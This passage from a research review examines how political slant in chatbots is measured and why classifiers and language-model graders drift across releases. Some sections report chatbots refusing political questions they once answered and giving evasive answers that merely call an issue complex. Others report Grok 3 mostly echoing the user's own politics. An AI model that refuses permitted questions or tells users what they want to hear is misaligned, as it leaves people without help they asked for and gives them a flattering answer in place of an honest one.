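Which party a model resembles also depends on what is compared. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses votes instead of phrases. For each bill, it records what share of each party's members of Congress voted the way a model preferred, then averages those shares over all the bills. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was closer to the Democrats, and the 70-billion-parameter version was closer to the Republicans. By Rozado's phrase scores, both the small and large versions of Llama 3, the previous release, were on the Democratic side. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models differ, and even a single model could easily use Democratic vocabulary while preferring the Republican side of many votes.

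The chatbots in Rozado's study may still lean left. Three other methods in the same report, including political questionnaires, also placed them left of centre. In a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of chatbot answers. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many of the Democrats among them did too. The topics were mostly questions of values, so the researchers doubt that people were mistaking facts for slant. Perceived slant isn't the same as bias either, but this evidence doesn't depend on a list of phrases, and it makes a left lean more plausible than the phrase scores could alone.

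The phrase scores are more reliable for comparing models with each other than for measuring one model's slant on its own. Gentzkow and Shapiro placed the same limit on their newspaper index, which can rank papers against each other but can't measure any of them against unbiased reporting. If two chatbots answer the same prompts and one uses clearly more Democratic phrases, uncertainty about the neutral point affects both scores equally. Rozado's overall ranking subtracts the average of all the models from each result before combining the four methods, so it can show that Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned further left than Grok, but not how far either was from the centre.

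## Comparing successive chatbot releases with a fixed classifier

Following one chatbot from release to release is harder than comparing several chatbots on the same date, because the classifier becomes more outdated between releases. This can make a chatbot seem to move left or right when its slant hasn't changed.

### How drift gets into the scores

A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score, so two releases that answered every prompt in identical words would score the same, however old the classifier was. A false change in slant can appear only if the later release words its answers differently and the classifier scores the new wording less accurately than the old wording.

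New events are the most obvious way for this to happen. In an answer about federal taxes, a 2024 release might discuss the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, while a 2026 release might discuss the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. A classifier trained on speeches up to 2022 can have a weight for the first name but not for the second. The choice of prompts also matters, because a question about the general case for a minimum wage leaves less room for new names than a question about the president's record.

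Old phrases can also change their party association, as "American people" did in Congress between 2008 and 2016, when it became more typical of Republicans. If two releases use the phrase equally often, a classifier trained on speeches from 2008 shows no change between them. That result is correct if the question is whether the chatbot has moved relative to the parties of 2008, but misleading if the question is which of today's parties it sounds like.

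A chatbot's writing style can change for reasons unrelated to politics, which also affects its scores. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to rate 40 actions of US presidents and explain each rating in a short comment. Halfway through, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its interface. The average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, which would give a word-count classifier much more text to score. This domain shift would look the same as temporal drift on a graph of scores over time.

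### Which errors cancel

The table compares two uses of a fixed classifier. An error cancels if it adds the same amount to both scores.

| Source of error | Two chatbots, same date | One chatbot, two releases |
|---|---|---|
| A score of zero isn't politically neutral | Cancels | Cancels |
| The prompts call for one party's phrases | Cancels if both get the same prompts | Cancels if the prompts stay the same |
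| The classifier's vocabulary is out of date | Mostly cancels | Remains |
| The chatbot has its own habits, such as long or cautious answers | Remains | Cancels only if the habits stay the same |

The effect of outdated vocabulary mostly cancels between two chatbots, but not completely, because their training data may end at different times. In September 2026, Vasilyev asked Anthropic's Claude models every day when their knowledge ended. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, while Opus 5 always answered the end of May. Such answers aren't reliable, but the training data of two chatbots tested on the same day could easily end several months apart, so one may have learned more recent political language than the other. Many chatbots can also search the web, so new phrases can enter their answers without a new release.

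Tracking two chatbots over the same period helps to distinguish a change in a chatbot's slant from the effects of an outdated classifier. If both seem to move five points to the right over the same two years, the classifier is an obvious possible cause. If only one seems to move, outdated vocabulary is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected the other's scores too. The check isn't conclusive, since developers face similar political and commercial pressures and might really change their chatbots in the same direction.

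### How falling accuracy becomes a trend

The size and direction of a false trend are easiest to work out for a classifier that labels every answer as either Republican or Democratic. Its sensitivity is the share of truly Republican-sounding answers that it labels Republican. Its specificity is the share of truly Democratic-sounding answers that it labels Democratic. "Truly" requires some outside standard, such as the judgement of careful readers who know how the parties talk now. The share of answers that the classifier labels Republican is then

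observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first part counts the Republican-sounding answers that the classifier recognises, and the second counts the Democratic-sounding ones that it gets wrong.

In the following examples, 30% of a chatbot's answers truly sound Republican in every release. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study of chatbots.

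| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly labelled Republican | Wrongly labelled Republican | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.5% | 10.5% | 36% |
| Later release, both rates lower | 0.65 | 0.65 | 19.5% | 24.5% | 44% |
| Later release, only sensitivity lower | 0.60 | 0.85 | 18% | 10.5% | 28.5% |

If both rates fall from 0.85 to 0.65, the observed share rises from 36% to 44%, and the chatbot seems to have moved towards the centre. The classifier mislabels more answers of both kinds, but the increase is larger for Democratic-sounding answers because there are more of them.

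If sensitivity alone falls to 0.60, the observed share drops to 28.5% and the chatbot seems to have moved left. This could happen if Republicans replaced their vocabulary faster than Democrats, so that the classifier still recognised Democratic phrases but missed many new Republican ones.

When the two rates are equal, the formula simplifies. With *a* for both rates,

observed share = ½ + (2a − 1) × (true share − ½)

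As *a* falls towards 0.5, or chance, the observed share approaches 50% whatever the true share is. Most evidence places chatbots somewhat left of centre, so a classifier that loses accuracy equally on both parties would tend to make them appear to drift right. Several studies of successive releases have reported such a drift, so it matters which instruments they used.

At a true share of 30%, each point of accuracy lost adds 0.4 points to the observed share. If accuracy fell by about 1.4 points a year, as it did in the early Senate data, the observed share would show a false rise of about half a point a year. If accuracy fell by 7 points a year, roughly the rate at which F1 fell for tweets, the false rise would be nearly 3 points a year. Developers often publish releases only months apart, so ordinary decay should matter little between successive releases. Lost accuracy could matter a great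 deal over four or five years, or if political language changed as suddenly as it seems to have in the Senate around 2009.

Decay can also hide a real change. Suppose both rates fall to 0.65 and the observed share stays at 36%. The true share of Republican-sounding answers would have fallen from 30% to about 3%.

The formula also qualifies the earlier table's comparison of two chatbots on the same date. If one has a true share of 30% and the other 50%, the observed gap is 14 points when both rates are 0.85 and only 6 points when they are 0.65. The ranking stays the same but the gap shrinks, because this kind of error rescales the scores rather than just adding a constant. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the ranking reverses. A classifier that mostly swaps the parties, as the Senate decision trees did, could show a chatbot moving left when it was moving right.

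A researcher who knew both rates for each release could correct the observed shares, but nobody seems to have measured these rates for party classifiers applied to chatbot text.

### What studies of successive releases have found

Much of the evidence on how chatbots change over time comes from questionnaires, most often given to OpenAI's models. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave both models the Political Compass Test 100 times each. Respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and are scored on an economic axis, from left (negative) to right (positive), and a social axis, from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). GPT-3.5 averaged −6.6 on the economic axis and −6.1 on the social one, and GPT-4 averaged −5.4 and −4.7. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but Weber and colleagues considered its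 size negligible.

"Turning right", a later study by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, used the same test. According to Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, the researchers collected 3,000 responses from each model, using three accounts in case the answers depended on who was asking. All the versions stayed in the libertarian left, but the newer ones were clearly further to the right. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used several questionnaire prompts and specified each model by a dated identifier, so that OpenAI couldn't replace it unnoticed during the study. They too found newer models less left-leaning.

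An outdated party classifier can't have caused any of these shifts, because the test calculates the chatbot's position from which of the offered answers it picks. The result doesn't depend on whether the chatbot says "estate tax" or "death tax", or on whether the party in Congress that favors either phrase has changed.

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used questions closer to what people ask chatbots. It put the same 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and came from real regulatory changes. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged over time.

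The timing is weak evidence that the developers changed the models' politics, because a new version also brings newer training text, which would make an outdated party classifier's scores jump at releases too. The short period is a better reason to doubt that ageing party vocabulary could explain such a shift, since at the rate of the early Senate results, a party classifier would lose about one point of accuracy in 36 weeks. The hedging is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a model that starts slightly left of centre and commits itself less often will move towards the middle on average.

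*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, covers more developers. The researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center, using the prompt wording from tests Rozado published in 2024 so they could compare the results. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved noticeably to the right. The researchers asked each question three times and used the most common answer. This method could easily miss a shift as small as the one in *Changing Tunes*, so their result doesn't really conflict with the studies of OpenAI's models.

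Barmettler looked for a trend in a larger set of models and found none. In 12 pairs of earlier and later models tested on a Swiss questionnaire, six moved in one direction and six in the other. But 12 pairs are too few to rule out a trend. Even if three quarters of all later models had moved in the same direction, a test of this size would have detected it only about 39% of the time.

The largest dataset comes from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far these moved over time. This method can detect a change in the answers, but not whether their slant moved left or right. Some models' answers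 changed abruptly from one day to the next. According to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, where several of the researchers worked, some of these changes matched model updates and others had no visible cause.

Together, the questionnaire results make it fairly plausible that OpenAI's models moved slightly to the right, and this evidence does not depend on party vocabulary. There is less evidence for other developers, and it is less consistent. None of these results shows whether a party classifier would have found the same trend.

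### Fixed questions age too

A questionnaire avoids the problem of outdated phrases, but it can still stop measuring the same thing, for example if a newer release answers in a different style. In Weber and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3% of the time. GPT-4's averages were also about a fifth closer to zero on both axes. If strong answers count for more than mild ones in the final result, some of this apparent moderation may come from GPT-4 choosing "disagree" where GPT-3.5 chose "strongly disagree".

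A newer release may also refuse questions that an older one answered. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave GPT-4 the same 1,506 opinion poll questions in March and June 2023. It answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. An average over the June answers would cover only about 330 questions, which probably aren't representative. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between the two months. Running the same version twice changed no more than 7% of opinions, so most of the change in GPT-3.5 wasn't chance. Brookings had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused far more often than the previous Sonnet, and with Gemini, which refused consistently.

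Some researchers count a refusal as a neutral answer, which can conceal a large change. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The simulated users revealed their politics in small talk before asking for Grok's view. A language model then rated the answers from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10. With refusals counted as 5, the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so the change looked small.

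The pattern was different among answers that took a position. Grok 3 mostly agreed with whoever was asking, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. It also took a position much earlier in the conversation. A party classifier would have the same problem with refusals. Polite refusals contain few partisan phrases, so they would pull the average towards the score the classifier gives to text without any.

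The political situation behind a question can also change. Cen and colleagues asked the models which candidate they associated with traits such as "competent" or "charismatic". After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in August 2024, Biden's scores fell for nearly every trait except "incompetent", even though the wording of the questions hadn't changed. Cen and colleagues had planned for this by separating questions whose answers should depend on the news from those whose answers should stay the same.

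Finally, the name of a release doesn't always identify one system. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September 2026, Vasilyev found Claude Opus 5 unusually neutral. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of the presidential actions as zero, compared with at most 2.5% on other days, and it expressed doubt about twice as often. Opus 5 went back to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Someone who tested Opus 5 on the 21st and Opus 5.5 on the 22nd could have credited the new release with a change that Opus 5 had also undergone overnight.

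In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits will miss changes like this and call for continuous monitoring. Their system, AI Watchman, sends the same prompts to chatbots every week and records refusals. The prompts are drawn from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why. They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, because a model's answers vary even within a single day.

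Weekly monitoring would catch sudden changes and date them much more precisely than a yearly test. It wouldn't correct the errors of an ageing classifier, though, because it would score every week's answers with the same outdated phrase list.

### When the instrument changes the answer

Classifiers and questionnaires both age, but switching to a better instrument partway through a series of releases could badly distort the comparison, as Barmettler's Swiss study shows. The study used Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates, and a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight leading models gave enough answers to both for a comparison.

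For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between how far right a party stands and how often the model agreed with it. A negative correlation means that the model agreed more with the left. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more often than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more often than with the Social Democrats.

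If someone had tested an older release with the questionnaire and a newer one with the referendums, the chatbot would have seemed to move from the left to the centre even if it hadn't changed. Adjusting for a constant difference between the instruments wouldn't solve this, because a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it sided with on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. The two instruments seem to measure different things, so there may be no way to convert one result into the other.

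One possible reason is that the questionnaire covers general policies, while the referendums concern specific laws. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that tends to reject change would agree with them less, whatever its ideology. Grok answered yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A party classifier could have the same weakness if cautious wording were more typical of one party.

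Even the language of the questions can matter. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of drift usually assume the test language makes no difference. Comparisons of releases should therefore keep both the questions and their language fixed.

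Age also affects the Swiss instruments. The Smartvote questions date from the 2023 election, and some of them will matter less to Swiss politics each year. A newer model is more likely to have been trained on the result of an old referendum, and it might repeat that result instead of evaluating the proposal. Barmettler checked this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant difference, but the later group was small.

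### The test that is still missing

No published study seems to have applied one fixed party classifier to successive releases of the same chatbot and checked whether the classifier stayed accurate. Rozado used phrase scores to compare models with each other, not to track one model over time.

Wang and colleagues used the same phrase weights to compare the same Reddit users' comments from before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Metaxa and Engler summarise the result as a growing ideological division. Classifier decay is an unlikely cause, because a classifier that loses accuracy evenly pulls everyone's scores towards the middle and should make liberals and conservatives look more alike. But the comments came from Reddit users, some of whom had help from a chatbot, so this is not a direct comparison of successive chatbot releases.

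Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could give the same prompts to several dated releases and have readers who follow current politics label a sample of answers from each, without knowing which release produced them. Comparing the labels with the classifier's output would give its sensitivity and specificity for each release. If both rates held steady, the trend in the scores would probably be real. If they fell, researchers could use the formula to calculate how much of the trend came from the classifier.

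The main obstacle is that old releases become unavailable. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, and Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations had already been saved. For many early chatbots, the test is possible only if someone saved the full text of their answers, because nobody can check from the scores alone whether the classifier scored the answers correctly.

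## Language models as graders of slant

Many audits of chatbots now use a language-model grader instead of a classifier trained on politicians' speeches. The grader is a language model instructed to rate the political slant of another model's answers. Timoneda used one to rate Grok's answers on abortion. The researcher collects the answers, writes criteria for judging them, has the grader rate each answer against the criteria, and averages the ratings.

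Grading slant with a language model requires no training on labelled speeches, but the setup can still go out of date. The grader's training data ends at some point, the criteria reflect the politics of the year they were written, and the company that runs the grader can update or withdraw it.

### What current audits grade

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, rates every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The score measures how biased an answer is but not whether it leans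 left or right.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. A score of zero is hard to interpret, as it was for the phrase scores. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wanted didn't score zero.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help, made from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers and grades whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. Under the method documented in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above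 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

The *Washington Post* relied on a person for the main results of its June 2026 test, which Schaul describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). A reporter read 30-word answers to more than two dozen political questions and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the *Post* asked each question five times and had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, classify those answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, as The Decoder also reported. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

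These tests give very different impressions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, whereas the *Post* asked only political questions and left little room for a second point of view. Anthropic's test allows one-sided answers if the chatbot argues equally well for the other side when asked. Switching tests between releases would therefore distort a trend, as would switching between the Swiss questionnaire and referendums.

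Of these graders, only gpt-oss-20b is sure to remain available, because anyone can download its weights and keep them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its test description whether it will use the same grader for later releases.

### New graders with old criteria

A recent language model can still be given outdated instructions for grading slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied how much left- and right-leaning text language models learn from. They used two models from 2026, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to classify samples of training documents as left, neutral or right.

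Their instructions cover which positions a document supports, what it leaves out, and which partisan terms to look for. The right-leaning terms include "death tax" and "job creators", and the left-leaning ones include "estate tax" and "corporate welfare". Gentzkow and Shapiro found the same contrast between "death tax" and "estate tax" in speeches from 2005. A grader that followed the list literally would rate a neutral explanation of the estate tax as left-leaning because it used the tax's legal name. The list probably matters less here than in a phrase-based score, since the grade also depends on the document's positions. But the list can go out of date in the same way, and using a newer model doesn't update it.

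Ceron and colleagues checked their graders on 2,923 human-labelled US news articles from 2019. The graders identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the rest neutral. A balanced collection would therefore seem to lean right. This makes the study's main result more convincing, because the graders still found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

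How often graders miss articles can also vary with the kind of text. On 145 documents labelled by policy position, the same graders found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. The earlier formula for misclassified answers therefore applies to language-model graders too. If they started to miss more left-leaning answers over time, a chatbot would seem to move right. A check on articles from 2019 can't show whether this has happened by 2026.

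Criteria that describe what an answer does, such as covering only one side, should stay valid longer than a list of phrases, as the manifesto labels in Golub and Padó's study may have. But a grader still needs some knowledge of politics to apply them. Suppose an answer explains a law passed in 2027 and leaves out its opponents' main objection. If the grader's training data ended in 2025, it won't include that objection, and the grader may rate the answer as balanced. The grader might detect loaded wording but is much less likely to detect the omission.

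A test's topics can also become outdated. OpenAI took many of its topics from US party platforms, and Anthropic says its test doesn't anticipate future changes in political debates.

### Replacing the grader

Anthropic runs its even-handedness test before each launch. It later reported scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also includes a section on political even-handedness. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have improved by two points over Sonnet 4.5, but the scores are comparable only if the same grader produced both using the same criteria.

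The choice of grader could affect a model's score for even-handedness. When Anthropic checked a sample of answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time about whether a pair was even-handed. If all their disagreements went in the same direction, an 8% disagreement rate would make their overall scores differ by eight points, more than the three points separating the top four models in Anthropic's comparison.

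The agreement is also less impressive than 92% suggests, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for these two graders, which agreed 92% of the time. This implies that they would agree about 82% of the time by chance, since (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.55. Two graders that each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed would have the same rate of chance agreement. In a similar test, people agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic considers that comparison more informative than either figure alone.

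Changing the grader affected Llama 4's result the most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude rated such pairs as uneven. The graders had the same written criteria but seem to have weighted them differently. A new grader could therefore change the score of a chatbot with a particular style while leaving other scores almost unchanged, and subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct this.

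Instructions that work well for one grader can work badly for another. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 versions of their instructions on several models and measured macro F1. One version gave Llama 3.3 70B its best result, 0.72, and GPT-5.4 mini its worst, 0.49. With every other version, GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 0.70. Anyone who replaces a grader needs to test the new one, even if the instructions stay the same.

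Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, took more care than most to check their grader. They asked seven language models to analyse invented conflicts between two countries, then swapped the countries' names to see whether the analysis changed. They tested only models with downloadable weights so that others could reproduce the results, but their main grader was Claude Opus 4.5, accessed through Anthropic's servers. Other researchers won't be able to run that grader if Anthropic withdraws it.

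To check that the results didn't depend on Claude, Abboud and colleagues had GLM-4.7, a model from another company, rate all the pairs. The two graders ranked the models consistently. Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores. Finally, both graders rated some pairs again with the country names hidden, which had little effect. Researchers could similarly test how much a grader of political slant depends on what it has learned about particular names by replacing a law's name with a placeholder and seeing whether the ratings change.

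### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared error

Researchers often use several graders and treat their agreement as a sign that the ratings are reliable. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight language models on 20 political role-play scenarios, such as one about a friend's views on a city's decision to protect immigrants. Khetan and Khetan chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade the answers because these models seemed to have different political leanings in early tests.

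The graders rated ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and the ratings combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.91 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Khetan and Khetan also gave the graders three control answers with a known slant:

| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
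|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The graders put the control answers in the right order, but they scored the balanced answer well to the left of zero. Their scores for that answer also varied least, so checking how closely they agreed would not have revealed a possible error. Seven of the eight tested models averaged between +25 and +39, which is only about 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer. There was only one control answer of each kind, though, so the "balanced" answer may really have leaned left.

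A grader's rating can be split into three parts:

rating = true slant + shared error + individual error

Comparing graders reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose all graders share an error of 15 points to the left, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging three graders reduces that standard deviation to 6/√3, or about 3.5, but leaves the 15-point error unchanged.

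Graders from different companies could well share errors because they learn from similar text. Ceron and colleagues compared four collections of training text from three model families, chosen to minimize overlap between families. The collections' positions on eight policy issues still had an average correlation of 0.96. Graders trained at about the same time also lack information about the same later events, so they may become outdated together as politics changes and continue to agree with each other.

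### Comparing conditions and comparing years

Errors in the neutral point matter less when researchers study only differences between ratings. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured such differences for 13 models. Each model commented on short descriptions of events, sometimes after being told the user's political identity, opinion, or both. Three graders rated the comments from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. The researchers then subtracted the rating of the comment made without user information from the rating of each comment made with it.

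Fu and colleagues assume that any grader bias is "approximately stable across conditions", so that it cancels in the subtraction. This is reasonable in their experiment, because the same graders rate comments on the same events and only the information about the user changes. The assumption is much less safe when comparing releases from 2024 and 2028. The later answers would discuss events that may not be in the grader's training data, probably in a different style, and the original grader might no longer be available.

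The bias also has to be constant to cancel out. In PoliticsBench, the right-leaning control answer scored 78 points away from the balanced one, and the left-leaning answer only 35. The right-leaning answer may have been more extreme. But if the graders exaggerate movement to the right, a chatbot that moved equally far in each direction would seem to have moved further right, even with the same graders throughout.

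Graders also agree less about changes in models' positions than about the positions themselves. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between any two graders was at least 0.91 for the models' original positions, but between 0.38 and 0.76 for the shifts caused by the user's identity and opinion together. Each shift is the difference between two ratings, so it combines the errors of both, while much of the real difference between models cancels out. The same applies to a change between two chatbot releases, so graders that agree closely on how far each release leans may still disagree about whether the chatbot's slant changed.

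### Do these graders hold up better over time?

Language-model graders may resist drift, mainly because they can use the meaning of a whole answer. A word-count classifier with no weight for "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" ignores the name, but a language model that has never seen it can still recognise an argument that the law cuts taxes for the rich. A language model can also tell that a Democrat who calls "death tax" a slogan is criticising the phrase.

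These graders are often more accurate too. GPT-4o's ratings of television news were much closer to people's ratings than were scores based on phrases from Congress. In Ceron and colleagues' test on news articles, the two graders together had a macro F1 of 0.73, while the better of two fine-tuned classifiers reached 0.59. But higher accuracy on one set of texts doesn't show that a grader loses accuracy more slowly. To show that, researchers need to test it on texts from different periods.

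In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models classify passages from speeches as showing solidarity with migrants, opposing it, both or neither. They removed each speaker's name and party from the input and compared the models' labels with those of trained student assistants. They used an original test set and a second set of 756 passages from the 1860s to the 1950s. The table shows macro F1 scores. Its first row compares one annotator's labels with the consensus of the others.

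| | Original test set | Passages from the 1860s to 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B each lost 13 points on the older passages, but the human annotators lost 20. This suggests that much of the drop came from the passages being harder to classify. GPT-5 did as well as a typical annotator on them, so there's no sign that it had more trouble with old language than people did. BERT's score barely changed, but it started low and stayed below the others.

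The result is encouraging, with two reservations. The annotators, like the models, were reading old speeches with present-day knowledge, so both could have misunderstood the same passages. The models were also all newer than the speeches, so they could have learned about the events and arguments of the time from later texts, but a fixed grader used on future chatbot releases would be older than the answers it rates. No published study seems to have kept such a grader unchanged for several years and checked its accuracy on each new year's political text.

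Kostikova and colleagues also found that different models tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three models scored 0.72 on the original test set and 0.59 on the older passages, only two points better than gpt-oss-120B alone on both.

Some of these shared mistakes changed the historical conclusions. In the models' labels, solidarity rested mainly on the idea that migrants belonged to the community, whereas compassion for people in need was more common in the human labels. A model can therefore classify individual passages about as well as a person and still give a misleading account of how a debate changed.

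To correct this, the researchers used a method called design-based supervised learning, which combines the models' labels for all passages with human labels for a sample. For each passage, the corrected value is

Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π) × (Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the human label that a statistical model predicts from the graders' labels, and Y is the actual human label. R is 1 if people labelled the passage and 0 if they didn't, and π is the share of passages from that decade that people labelled.

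Suppose there are 1,000 passages from one decade and people label 100 of them, so π is 0.1. Of all the passages, 400, or 40%, are predicted to express solidarity. In the labelled sample, 40 are predicted to do so, but people find 50. Each labelled passage stands for ten, so the ten missing cases add 100 to the predicted 400, and the corrected share is 50%.

Kostikova and colleagues had people label passages from every decade because the passages were unevenly spread over time and the sample needed to cover the whole period. To correct a trend in a chatbot's slant in the same way, people would need to label a sample of answers from every release. Reusing a correction from an older release would mean assuming that the grader makes the same mistakes on the new release's answers.

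## Updating a classifier without losing comparability

Human labels from every release can correct an ageing classifier's results, but the more obvious remedy is to retrain it on recent speeches. Retraining improves its accuracy on current language but also changes what the scores mean, because the classifier then compares the chatbot with parties that have changed.

### The Democrats of 2012 or the Democrats of today

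A classifier trained on speeches from 2012 measures whether a chatbot's new release is closer to the Democrats of 2012 than the last one was, while one trained on this year's speeches measures whether it is closer to today's Democrats. The two can give different results even if the chatbot never changes.

A retrained classifier can show a chatbot's slant changing when only the parties have changed. For example, on a scale of partisan wording, the average Democrat of 2012 might stand at −1 and the average Republican at +1. A chatbot at −0.5 would be halfway from the midpoint to the Democrats. If the parties moved to −2 and +2 by 2026 and the chatbot still gave the same answers, it would be only a quarter of the way to the Democrats, and a retrained classifier would show it moving towards the centre. If only the Republicans had moved, to +3, the midpoint would be +1 and the chatbot would be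 three quarters of the way to the Democrats.

Testing whether a developer has changed its chatbot requires a classifier trained on a fixed set of speeches, since otherwise a change in how Congress talks could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. To find out which party the chatbot will sound like to voters in 2026, researchers need a classifier trained on the parties' current speech. The fixed classifier becomes less useful over time because speeches from 2012 can't be used to tell which party's wording an answer about a 2025 law resembles.

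### Retraining on newer speech

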